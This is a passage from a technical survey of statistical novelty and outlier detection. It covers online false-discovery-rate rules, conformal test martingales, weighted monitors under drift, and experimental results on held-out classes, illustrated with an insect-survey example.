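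| LORD with discounting and delayed refills | Each p-value depends only on the last few | Modified, discounted FDR |
| e-LORD, e-SAFFRON | Each nominal e-value averages at most 1 given past decisions | FDR |
| e-LOND | Nothing about dependence | FDR |

The *modified FDR* is the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms. It can be far lower than the FDR. Suppose nine out of ten survey teams get 100 true alarms each and the tenth gets only one alarm, which is false. The FDR is 10%, but the modified FDR is 0.1/90.1, or about 0.1%.

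The third row is a theorem from Fisher (2021), *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence*. Fisher also shows that the condition in the second row requires each p-value to be independent of the information that set its cut-off, unless the p-values are needlessly large. If insects arrive net by net and the nets are independent of one another, a team can meet this requirement by setting each net's cut-offs using only the alarms from earlier nets.

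A reused calibration set breaks the condition, because it links every p-value to every other. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, derive the exact dependence. With n calibration insects, a new nominal insect can take any of n + 1 ranks among them. If N_j of the t − 1 earlier nominal insects took rank j, the next one takes it with probability

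(1 + N_j)/(n + t).

With 99 calibration insects, the first new insect outscores all of them with probability 1/100. If it does, the second does so with probability 2/101, almost twice as high, because the first result makes it more likely that the calibration scores are unusually low. LORD++ also raises its cut-off after an alarm, so it flags insects more readily just when another false alarm is more likely. Reused calibration sets satisfy positive dependence, which Zhang and colleagues list as sufficient for LORD++, but Fisher's theorem needs the other condition too.

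A team with plenty of calibration data can still reuse it by switching to the calibration-conditional p-values of Bates and colleagues or to e-LOND. Lu and colleagues instead update the calibration set as feedback arrives so that the nominal p-values are independent, and they control the modified FDR.

A sliding calibration set of the last n insects adapts to slow drift, but neighbouring p-values are dependent because they share most of their reference data. Rebjock and colleagues handle local dependence by delaying each refill until the dependence has ended, which here takes about n insects. With n = 999, the refill from an alarm would arrive roughly 1,000 insects later. Undetected aliens also enter the window and make the next aliens look more ordinary. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024), which applies a modified Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to stretches of a time series,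 finds that its FDR is very sensitive to the number of calibration points and restricts that number to particular values.

### Betting against uniform p-values

Conformal test martingales avoid this dependence by letting the reference pool grow. Each new insect gets a p-value from its rank among all insects so far, including itself, and then joins the pool. A random number breaks ties and spreads each rank evenly over its interval. If the whole stream is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, because the rank of the newest insect is independent of the order in which the earlier ones arrived.

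The gambler from the first section bets on these p-values. Before each insect arrives, she picks a number b between −2 and 2, and her money is then multiplied by 1 + b·(½ − p). A positive b is a bet on small p-values, which high-scoring insects produce. For uniform p-values the multiplier averages exactly 1, whatever b she picks. Here she starts with 1 unit and always uses b = 2, and a run of strange insects begins at insect 5:

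| Insect | p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.30 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 1.12 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.94 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 2.91 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 1.88 | 5.47 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 20.4 |

With an alarm threshold of c = 20, the monitor raises an alarm at insect 10.

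*Ville's inequality* (1939) limits her chance of ever reaching c units. Suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as she has c units. If the stream is exchangeable, every bet is fair, so her expected wealth is still 1 at any later time. Her wealth is never negative, so c times the probability that she has reached c by then cannot exceed 1. This is true for every length of stream, so the chance that she *ever* reaches c is at most 1/c. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) calibrates the threshold by simulating the distribution of her wealth exactly, which is possible because that distribution is the same for every exchangeable stream.

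The alarm applies only to the stream as a whole, so insect 1 may have been the first alien and insect 7 an odd mayfly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) stresses that conformal martingales also do not, in general, distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. If the pool starts empty and aliens are a constant 10% of the stream from the first day, the stream is exchangeable and there is no shift to detect.

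The table also shows an easy case, because every insect after the fourth is strange. Suppose instead that only a share α of the insects are alien, that each alien outscores every nominal insect, and that the clean pool is so large that new arrivals barely change it. With the best constant b, the gambler needs roughly 235 insects to reach 20 units at α = 10%, and about 20,000 at α = 1%. If she instead multiplies her money by 1.99 when p is at most 0.01 and by 0.99 otherwise, which is also a fair bet, she needs only about 780 insects at α = 1%, but she has to guess in advance where the unusual p-values will fall.

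### Test-time contamination

The growing pool has a drawback that *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) calls *test-time contamination*. After a change, the new insects join the pool and make later ones look ordinary. Suppose the pool starts with 1,000 clean insects, and every insect in the stream is alien and outscores all of them. The p-values are close to zero at first, but they average 0.05 after 100 aliens, 0.25 after 1,000 and 0.45 after 9,000. If nothing had changed, they would average 0.5. A gambler who has not reached the threshold early may never reach it.

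Keeping the pool fixed removes the contamination but brings back the dependence from reused calibration data. With 100 reference insects, the average p-value of future nominal insects typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03. A gambler who learns the direction of this error can keep profiting from it, and her wealth would reach 20 after roughly 600 nominal insects. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a monitor that reuses 500 frozen reference scores. The paper states that it does not prove validity for this reuse, and it checks false alarms only in experiments, at the stream lengths tested.

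Shaer and colleagues make the gambler pay a tax on every bet. Its size comes from Massart's inequality, which puts the estimated score curve within a margin ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one with probability 1 − δ. Up to a scaling constant κ, the multiplier becomes

1 + κ·(b·(½ − p) − |b|·ε), with b between −1 and 1.

If the curve is within the margin, no bet is favourable on nominal data, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c. The curve can fall outside the margin, so the overall limit is higher, at 14.5% for c = 20 and δ = 10%.

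The correction ε also makes rare aliens hard to detect. With 1,000 reference insects and δ = 10%, ε is 0.039. If aliens make up a fraction α of the stream, they lower the average p-value by at most α/2, even when they outscore every nominal insect. The gambler can therefore expect to profit only if α is above about 7.7%. With 100,000 reference insects, this threshold falls to about 0.8%.

### Shifts that come late

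The tax also makes every bet lose money on average before a change occurs, and the gambler has to win that money back afterwards. Shaer and colleagues reduce the loss by setting small bets to zero, but a good cut-off for "small" depends on when the change will come. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) removes the cut-off and the other tuning parameters.

They treat each bet as an investment in three assets: cash, which keeps its value, a full bet on small p-values and a full bet on large ones. A known investment strategy, the universal portfolio, averages over all fixed ways of dividing money among the three, weighted by how well each would have done so far. Liu, Prinster and Orabona start a new universal portfolio at every insect and divide the original unit of money among them in advance. Portfolio s gets

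ln 2 · (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2))

and holds cash until insect s arrives. Whenever the change comes, one portfolio is just starting and has lost nothing. It only has to grow from a small initial share.

That share adds little delay. For a change after 40 insects, the portfolio that starts next has about 0.0012 units and must grow by a factor of 17,000 to reach 20. For a change after 4,000, it has 0.0000025 units and must grow by a factor of 8 million. Because wealth grows exponentially after a detectable change, the larger growth takes only about 1.6 times as long, apart from the time the portfolio needs to learn which way to bet. By contrast, the delay for a constant bet grows in proportion to the quiet period.

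Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove that for any monitor that limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, the delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time of the change. Monitors with a weaker guarantee can avoid this growth. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure in effect gives a new gambler a full unit at every insect. It guarantees only that the average time until a false alarm is at least c insects, and it will eventually raise one.

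Kuang and Xia avoid the tax by using their formula for the next rank as the fair odds. If a gambler puts a share q_j of her money on rank j and that rank comes up, all her money is multiplied by q_j·(n + t)/(1 + N_j). The limit of 1/c then holds exactly, averaged over reference samples. But the odds adjust to the ranks already seen, including those of aliens. In a version that bets on a chosen feature of the ranks, the average payoff after an immediate change shrinks by a factor of (n + 1)/(n + t), nearly as fast as a growing pool dilutes its p-values. They also prove that a fixed number of reference inputs limits the power of every monitor whose false-alarm limit holds for all distributions.

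### Weighted martingales

All these monitors raise an alarm at any change, including a harmless change in how common the known species are. WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues, tries to adapt to such changes first. It uses weighted p-values, with the same density-ratio weights as in the section on drift, and runs two monitors:

1. One looks only at the inputs, such as the photographs, and bets that their distribution has changed.
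2. When its wealth passes a set level, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and estimates the weights from it, updating them as more inputs arrive.
3. The main monitor bets against the weighted p-values of scores that also use the true label, such as the size of a prediction error.

If the weights account for the change, the weighted p-values stay uniform and the main monitor does not raise an alarm. If both monitors raise an alarm, WATCH attributes it to a change in the inputs that is too extreme for the weights to correct. If only the main monitor does, WATCH attributes the alarm to a change in how labels relate to inputs.

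The theorem states that, if the weights are correct, the weighted p-values are independent and uniform, so Ville's inequality applies. Prinster and colleagues corrected this theorem after publication. The original version omitted a condition they call *bag sufficiency*, under which each new input may depend on which values came before but not on their order. They give a counterexample with three observations in which each p-value is uniform but the third depends on the second. The condition holds automatically for the kind of drift WATCH tests.

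The theorem applies to p-values that rank each input among all the data so far, but once adaptation begins, WATCH keeps its calibration set fixed to save computing time. Shaer and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with WATCH, found that reusing a fixed calibration set inflated false alarms in unweighted monitors.

Estimated weights cause the same difficulty with novel classes in a stream as in a batch, because a new species can affect the weights as if a known species had become more common. The main monitor can still detect that the labels are wrong, but only if an expert identifies the insects as they arrive, in which case the expert has already found the new species.

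## Experiments with held-out classes and stable nominal data

In the standard experiment, researchers hold out some classes of a labelled data set and treat them as aliens. For example, a survey team with 54 labelled taxa could train its detector on 40 of them and mix specimens of the other 14 into a test batch in a chosen proportion α.

Researchers normally split the data in these experiments at random, so most of the theorems' assumptions hold by design. The nominal inputs do not drift, and the novel-class examples in the mixed sample come from the same source as later ones. A guarantee should therefore hold unless the researchers took a shortcut that the proof does not cover. The experiments are more useful for measuring how loose a bound is, and how large the errors it doesn't limit are, than for testing the guarantee.

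Experiments with held-out classes cannot show how well the detector would do on new classes that are harder to recognise than the held-out ones. For example, if the 14 held-out taxa were all beetles, the results would not show how well the detector would pick up a new mayfly species next year that closely resembles a known one.

### How many aliens the mixed-sample method misses

Liu and colleagues first tested their algorithm on simulated data. Each nominal input consisted of nine independent numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In each alien, three or four of the nine numbers, chosen at random, were drawn with a mean of 3 instead. The detector was an Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values and gives a high score to points that are isolated after few splits.

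The algorithm received the true α and a q of 5%, so with unlimited data its recall would be 95%. Liu and colleagues measured the recall on 20,000 new aliens and averaged it over 100 repetitions, with n inputs in each sample:

| Alien fraction α | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 5,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.0% | 86.2% | 88.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 82.6% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
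| 10% | 90.6% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| 20% | 92.9% | 95.3% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

In the top left cell, the mixed sample contains a single alien.

The low values do not contradict Theorem 1, which allows for a sampling error ε on top of q. At α = 10% and n = 10,000, ε is 28%, so the theorem guarantees a recall of only 67%. At α = 1% it guarantees nothing. The cells near 95% are averages, and many individual runs fall below them. A team that needs 95% recall from its own samples has to set q below 5%.

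To measure how loose Theorem 1 is, Liu and colleagues calculated how much data it would require to guarantee the recall that 95 of the 100 runs reached. At α = 10% and n = 10,000, that recall was about 92%, and the guarantee would require 862,000 inputs per sample, 86 times as many. At α = 1% and the same n, the recall was about 85%, and the guarantee would require 9.3 million, 930 times as many. The bound is therefore looser when aliens are rarer, as the rough calculation in the section on mixed samples suggested.

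Rare aliens also make the false alarm rate erratic. The ideal threshold for 95% recall has a false alarm rate of 1.4%. With α = 1% and n = 10,000, half of the runs had a rate of 0.6% or less, because they set the threshold too high and missed more aliens than intended. But the average was 5.4%, because a few runs set it far too low. Replacing the estimated alien curve with the nearest valid one lowered the thresholds. At α = 1% and n = 100, this raised recall from 71% to 93%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 3% to 51%.

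### False alarms on real data

Liu and colleagues then hid classes in six data sets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), and in two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs). Tiny ImageNet had 200 known classes and 800 hidden ones, and its anomaly score came from a neural network's confidence in its top class. All the others used an Isolation Forest. With q = 5% and the true α, the averages were:

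| Data set | Inputs per sample | Recall, α = 10% | False alarm rate, α = 10% | Recall, α = 40% | False alarm rate, α = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 8,777 | 95.2% | 0.2% | 95.1% | 0.1% |
| Page blocks | 1,112 | 90.5% | 18.8% | 94.7% | 16.0% |
| Optical digits | 1,492 | 90.8% | 23.1% | 94.9% | 21.6% |
| Letter recognition | 802 | 89.8% | 23.6% | 94.3% | 24.4% |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 93.6% | 34.0% | 95.0% | 32.2% |
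| Landsat | 1,600 | 90.2% | 34.8% | 94.2% | 44.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5,263 | 91.2% | 63.8% | 94.9% | 67.3% |
| Covertype | 10,000 | 91.9% | 79.0% | 94.8% | 85.0% |

Recall depended mostly on the number of aliens in the mixed sample. It was lowest on the small data sets at α = 10%, where there were few aliens (about 80 for letter recognition).

The false alarm rate depended mostly on the detector, which explains its wide range on the UCI data, from 0.06% to 85.05%. Covertype had one of the largest samples, but its scores barely separated aliens from nominal inputs. At α = 10%, the algorithm caught 92% of the aliens but also flagged 79% of the nominal inputs. Flagging 92% of all inputs at random would have caught just as many aliens.

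### Wrong and estimated values of α

All those runs used the true α. Liu and colleagues repeated the UCI experiments with α set 0.2 to 1 percentage points too high. Recall rose by 0.1 to 4.7 points and the false alarm rate by 0 to 24.6 points.

Overestimating α raised the false alarm rate most for the good detectors. On Shuttle at α = 10%, the rate rose from 0.2% to 3.6% when the algorithm used 10.4% instead, and to 17.4% when it used 10.8%. In the earlier calculation, even a perfect detector began to raise false alarms when the algorithm used about 10.5%. On Covertype, the same two errors added less than three percentage points to a rate that was already 79%.

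In practice a team would estimate α, so Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators on simulated data with up to 1,000 inputs per sample:

- Four were versions of Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari's kernel method, with two stopping rules, applied either to the raw data or to anomaly scores.
- Two used the slope of an ROC curve, each with a different classifier.
- One applied Patra and Sen's method to the outputs of a classifier.
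- SPY adds some clean inputs to the mixed sample as "spies". Their scores show which mixed inputs are almost certainly alien, and a second classifier, which learns from those, counts the aliens.
- The ninth was their own variant of Patra and Sen's method. Instead of using a fixed cut-off for the distance to a valid curve, it simulates how large that distance would be if the candidate fraction were right. It stops at the first candidate whose distance lies in the middle half of the simulated distances.

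The kernel method on raw data greatly overestimated α when both α and the samples were small, and using scores reduced the error somewhat. The ROC estimators tended to underestimate α, while the kernel methods and Liu and colleagues' own method tended to overestimate it. All estimates except SPY's approached the true value as the samples grew.

On the UCI data, Liu and colleagues dropped the four kernel versions because they took too much computing. SPY consistently overestimated α and caused many false alarms. The other four estimators performed similarly, and with more data their recall came close to 95% and their false alarm rates came close to those with the true α. Liu and colleagues' own estimator was among the best, but it seriously underestimated α on Covertype with Isolation Forest scores. They recommend computing it alongside the Patra-Sen and random-forest ROC estimates, then using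 their own if the three agree and the ROC estimate otherwise.

These results are encouraging, but the simulated aliens differed enough from the nominal inputs that α₀ was about equal to α. The simulations therefore do not test what happens when irreducibility fails.

### Unlucky calibration samples

The conformal limit on the FDR holds only on average over calibration samples, so Bates and colleagues simulated 100 teams to see how much the FDR varies from team to team. Each team had 1,000 training inputs, 1,000 calibration inputs and 100 test batches of 1,000 inputs, 10% of them alien. They calculated each team's FDR as the share of its alarms that were false, averaged over its test batches.

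With f = 10% and ordinary conformal p-values, the average over all teams stayed within the limit, but more than a tenth of the teams exceeded it. With calibration-conditional p-values and δ = 10%, at least nine teams in ten stayed within it.

They repeated the experiment on seven real data sets with an Isolation Forest, f = 20% and Storey's correction for the nominal share. The columns for unlucky teams show the FDR that a tenth of the teams exceeded.

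| Data set | FDR of unlucky teams, ordinary | FDR of unlucky teams, conditional | Aliens found, ordinary | Aliens found, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 (network break-ins) | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
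| Cover | 29.7% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| ALOI (images of objects) | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the detector is good, the stronger guarantee hardly reduces the share of aliens found. When the detector is mediocre, the reduction can be large, as on the digits, where the share fell from 42% to 10%. On ALOI, both methods met their guarantees because they detected nothing.

Bates and colleagues also tested whether a group of inputs contains any aliens, which is an easier question. At f = 10%, ordinary p-values identified 60% of the contaminated groups on the mammography data and 97% on the digits, while conditional p-values identified 33% and 81%. A taxonomist would still have to search each flagged group for the aliens. In simulated groups without aliens, Fisher's test on ordinary p-values raised too many false alarms, especially when the groups were large, as their theorem predicts.

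### Scores that learn from the test batch

The detectors in those experiments learned only from clean data. Marandon and colleagues tested what AdaDetect gains by also learning from the batch. Each run had 5,000 clean inputs, of which 1,000 served for calibration, and a batch of 1,000 with 100 aliens. The limit f was 10%, and the average share of false alarms over 100 runs never exceeded it. The average share of aliens found varied enormously:

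| Data set | Isolation Forest, clean data only | AdaDetect with a random forest | AdaDetect with an SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% | 85% |
| Credit card fraud | 39% | 85% | 68% |
| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% | 66% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 43% |
| Musk (molecules) | 0% | 4% | 40% |
| MNIST | 0% | 3% | 52% |

No classifier was best in every experiment. On MNIST, with 4s as the clean digits and 9s as the aliens, AdaDetect found 93% of the 9s when it used a convolutional network, a type designed for images. A convolutional network that learned only from the clean 4s found 3%. Marandon and colleagues conclude that the gain came from learning to separate two groups rather than from a better representation of the images.

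In a second application, the clean data were stars of constant brightness and the aliens were variable stars, which have colours similar to those of constant stars. Half of the stars in each batch of 100 were variable. AdaDetect with a random forest found the most variable stars, while a method that estimates the densities of both groups found none.

Aliens made up 10% of the batches in the table and half of those in the star experiment, so a classifier had many aliens to learn from. Marandon and colleagues warn that when aliens are very rare, a detector trained only on clean data can do better than such a classifier.

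Results from different experiments are hard to compare even on the same data set. With an Isolation Forest on Shuttle, Bates and colleagues found 98% of the aliens and Marandon and colleagues found 45%. In a 2026 demonstration of their software, Hennhöfer and colleagues found 99% in a batch where 18% of the alarms were false. The two higher figures are for f = 20% and the lower one for f = 10%. Bates and colleagues also had about five times as much training data as Marandon and colleagues.

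### Aliens against a familiar background

The errors that must be accepted under each guarantee thus depend on how well the score separates the two groups. Familiar backgrounds in images are a common reason for poor separation. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath (2023) trained a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where most waterbirds appeared over water. One set of aliens showed water or land without a bird. Another showed house numbers, so both the objects and the backgrounds were new to the classifier.

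The AUC was generally lower for aliens with familiar backgrounds. The same was true of coloured digits and photographs of faces. For scores based on the classifier's confidence, the AUC fell further as the link between background and label in the training data strengthened, sometimes to 50% or less, which is no better than chance. Zhang and Ranganath credit Ming, Yin and Li with first reporting the effect in 2022. Their explanation is that the classifier partly recognises waterbirds by the water, which also makes it confident that a boat on a lake is a waterbird.

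Aliens in real use generally have familiar backgrounds. An insect survey, for instance, photographs every specimen in the same laboratory. Experiments that take their aliens from an unrelated data set therefore often make detection look too easy. Holding out classes from a single data set usually avoids this problem.

Zhang and Ranganath reduced the effect by reweighting the training images so that the background no longer predicted the label. On the bird photographs, this raised the AUC from 82.1% to 86.9%. If the scores of both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, the improvement would lower the false alarm rate at 95% recall from 63% to 52%. The method requires knowing in advance which feature is irrelevant, though using the outer border of each image worked about as well as using background labels.

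### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no such repair solves the underlying problem. Scores from a classifier trained only on known classes measure either how far an input's features are from those of the training data or how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose. Neither kind of score measures whether the input belongs to a new class. A classifier trained to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from a truck, so it may give both the same features.

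Their smallest example is a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When dogs were the novel class, a score based on feature distance had an AUC of 53.7%.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in modern image models. For each model, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled features of both nominal and alien images. No team could train one for unknown classes, and Li and colleagues treat its performance as the upper limit for any score based on those features. The largest model was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, pretrained on internet-scale data. On photographs of classes outside ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 classes, even its oracle had an AUC below 95%. Under the same assumption of normal scores, an AUC of 95% means a false alarm rate of about 25% at 95% recall.

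Existing scores did much worse than the oracle. A large part of the gap came from features that were irrelevant to the aliens being tested. In four smaller models, computing the distance only along the most useful directions raised the AUC by more than ten points on average. But these directions differed between sets of aliens, and using the best ones for one set made the other sets harder to detect.

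Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty failed for other reasons. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure about them. The AUC for telling these photographs from aliens was only about 60%. Across 14 models, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate missed more than 60% of the aliens on average.

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model, after training it to label pairs of sentences as agreeing, contradicting or neutral. At a 5% false alarm rate, it missed more than 95% of the pairs from one other dataset and more than 92% from a second, hardly better than flagging 5% of all pairs at random. The first dataset uses the same three labels, so it tests for changed nominal inputs more than for new classes.

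Adding an "unknown" class to the classifier, one of the usual remedies, helped only with aliens that resembled the examples in that class. A network with keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class, classified bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice.

Modelling the density of nominal data does not solve the problem either. Suppose nominal inputs are normal with mean 0 and aliens are normal with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model gives the highest anomaly scores to the inputs farthest from 0, and its AUC is 85.5%. Using the input's value as the score gives 92.1%, but this requires knowing that the aliens lie on the high side.

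### Replies to the argument

The argument does not affect the validity of the guarantees, which hold whatever the quality of the scores, as the Covertype results illustrate. It does give reason to doubt that a larger classifier alone will provide these guarantees with little loss of detection power.

Some of the measured error can also be reduced. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. Their oracle is linear, so a more flexible classifier might separate features that the oracle could not, and some of the error they call irreducible may be avoidable. Zhang and Ranganath's weighting recovered some of the performance lost to shared backgrounds.

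Errors in a benchmark can also cause low detection scores. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose supposedly novel classes included one that the classifier had trained on. Correcting this raised the AUC from 32.6% to 91.1%. This result does not refute Li and colleagues, whose evidence comes from benchmarks without that flaw.

The most important reply is that the argument applies mainly to scores learned from nominal data alone. Li and colleagues say that a detector should estimate how likely an input is under the alien distribution relative to the nominal one. Blanchard and colleagues' detector and AdaDetect learn to rank inputs by this ratio, using the aliens in an unlabelled mixed sample. On MNIST, learning from the mixed sample raised the share of aliens found from 3% to 93%.

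However, this only works for aliens that already appear often enough in the mixed sample. Li and colleagues give the example of autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar objects are different each time. The first time such an object appears, a detector can learn only from nominal data, so their objection applies in full.

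## Experiments with drifting data and dependent streams

To test a method under drift, researchers have to change the nominal inputs and still know which inputs are alien. They usually start from labelled data and draw some kinds of nominal input more often for the test batch than for the clean sample. This changes how common each kind is but not how it looks. Because the researchers chose the sampling probabilities, they also know the exact weights, which a survey team would have to estimate.

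### Weighted p-values with the true weights

Jin and Candès simulated inputs with 50 features. Each nominal input was one of 50 fixed points plus normal noise with a variance of 1. Each alien was one of the same points plus noise with a variance between 1 and 4, so the weakest aliens were indistinguishable from nominal inputs. Each run had 1,000 training inputs, 1,000 calibration inputs and a batch of 1,000, of which 10% to 50% were alien. Nominal inputs with high values in the first five features were more common in the batch than in the clean sample.

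The detector was a one-class SVM, f was 10%, and every method received the true weights. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the longer procedure's FDR stayed below (1 − α)·10% in every setting, as its theorem guarantees. The plain Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on weighted p-values has no such finite-sample guarantee, but it also stayed within the 10% limit and found almost the same number of aliens.

They also used records of 41,188 marketing calls by a bank, treating the 4,640 successful calls as the aliens. The test batches of about 3,700 calls contained more clients who were older, married, educated and housed than the clean sample did. The FDR again stayed within its limit at targets of 20%, 50% and 80%. The two procedures disagreed on at most five calls per batch. A one-class SVM trained only on nominal calls found far fewer successful calls than a classifier that had also seen examples of them.

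Every method in both experiments used the weights, so the results do not measure how much the FDR rises without them. A side theorem by Jin and Candès gives a rough answer for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on unweighted p-values. It bounds a version of the FDR in which a false alarm on input x counts for 1/w(x). If the theorem carries over from their selection problem to outlier detection, the ordinary FDR is at most about f times the largest weight, when the weights average 1 on the clean data. The sampling rules give a largest weight of about 2.1 in the simulation, so ignoring the drift could have raised the FDR there to about 21%. In the bank data the largest weight is about 1.45, and the FDR could have risen from 20% to 29%.

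These experiments confirm that the weighted methods work when the weights are correct, but both drifts were mild. They provide little evidence about drift as large as that in the colder river, where a stonefly has a weight of 20 and 66% of the alarms were false without weights.

### CoNoC against domain discriminators

Wald and Saria tested CoNoC, which needs no weights, on two real data sets. In MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records, the hidden class was one diagnosis, such as pneumonia. In Tabula Muris, a data set of gene activity in mouse cells, it was one cell type. In each repetition, they drew the frequencies of the remaining classes at random, separately for the clean sample and the deployment data. The hidden class made up 0.5% to 6% of the deployment data.

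They compared CoNoC with a *domain discriminator*, which is a classifier trained to tell clean data from deployment data, and with propensity weighting, which estimates the ratio of the two densities and reweights the clean data by it. The table gives each method's score as a share of the best score in the same repetition, averaged over 15 repetitions for MIMIC-III and 8 for Tabula Muris. The second measure, average precision, summarises the share of alarms that are true across all thresholds.

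| Method | AUC, MIMIC-III | AUC, Tabula Muris | Average precision, MIMIC-III | Average precision, Tabula Muris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 0.940 | 0.954 | 0.797 | 0.815 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.959 | 0.953 | 0.854 | 0.428 |
| CoNoC | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

CoNoC had the best AUC in 18 of the 23 repetitions and the best average precision in 20. The gaps were wider for average precision because aliens were rare, so a few highly ranked nominal inputs could fill the top of the list with false alarms. On Tabula Muris, propensity weighting matched the domain discriminator's AUC but had only about half the discriminator's average precision.

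These scores are relative, so a method can be the best in a repetition and still perform poorly. Neither measure depends on the threshold. The experiments therefore support the claim that CoNoC ranks aliens better under drift, but do not test the theorem's limit on the overall risk.

Wald and Saria set β, the permitted false alarm rate on clean data, to 1% throughout. A lower β improved the results on Tabula Muris, where a classifier trained on the true labels could separate the hidden cell type almost perfectly, but not on MIMIC-III, where even such a classifier made errors. When they left the nominal data unchanged, CoNoC was no better than the other methods.

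### Open-set label shift

Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven data sets of images, text and gene activity. They hid several classes, merged them into one new class, and split the examples of each known class at random between the labelled data and the unlabelled deployment data. The known classes therefore changed in frequency but not in appearance. The new class made up between 22% (CIFAR-10) and 64% (Tabula Muris) of the deployment data.

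PULSE estimates the class frequencies from the data. One alternative, a domain discriminator, ignores the change in frequencies. Another estimates the share of each known class separately and assigns the remainder to the new class. The table shows the average error in the alien fraction α, in percentage points.

| Data set | Domain discriminator | Separate estimate per class | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
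| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 33.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (the same, with more classes) | 4.6 | 29.8 | 7.8 |
| Entity30 (photographs) | 13.5 | 39.4 | 5.4 |
| Newsgroups (online posts) | 17.6 | 37.3 | 6.1 |
| Tabula Muris (mouse cells) | 7.1 | 30.7 | 5.8 |
| BreakHis (tumour images) | 9.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| DermNet (skin diseases) | 8.3 | 31.3 | 4.3 |

PULSE had the smallest error on every data set except CIFAR-100, where the domain discriminator did better. Separate estimates failed badly on most data sets, which agrees with the earlier calculation that small errors add up over many classes.

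PULSE also caught 88.4% of the new-class images on CIFAR-10 and 63.5% on CIFAR-100, while the domain discriminator caught 30.6% and 39.1%. The separate classifiers caught about 99% on both, but they did so by labelling most images as new. On CIFAR-100 they labelled only 22.6% of the known images correctly, compared with 66.4% for the original classifier, which cannot reject anything.

Garg and colleagues also tried five published methods for adapting a classifier to new data that may contain unknown classes. On CIFAR-100, these methods detected between 1.2% and 81.6% of the images from unknown classes. Some of them reject an input when the classifier's uncertainty passes a fixed cut-off, and a cut-off that suits one data set or proportion of unknown-class inputs may not suit another. Tuning the cut-off improved these methods.

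PULSE estimates α well by the standards of this field, but many of its estimates are too rough for Liu and colleagues' miss-rate algorithm. On Tabula Muris, where the true α is 64%, an error of 5.8 points could mean an estimate of 69.8%. With q = 5%, that estimate would force a false alarm rate of at least 40%, even with a perfect detector. An estimate 5.8 points too low would break the guarantee on misses.

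The experiments are also designed to satisfy the central assumption, so they do not test PULSE on known classes that change in appearance, as a mayfly species does between May and September. Garg and colleagues leave that test to future work.

### Online FDR rules when anomalies are rare

Rebjock and colleagues studied time series, where neighbouring values depend on each other. They compute each p-value from a forecast of the next value given the past. A catch of 40 mayflies may be unusual for the year but ordinary the day after a catch of 38. This removes the dependence if the forecasting model is right, but the p-values are only as valid as that model.

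The simulated nominal values had mean 0 and the anomalies had mean 3, both normal with a standard deviation of 1. As anomalies became rarer, the share of them that LORD, SAFFRON and ADDIS detected fell towards zero.

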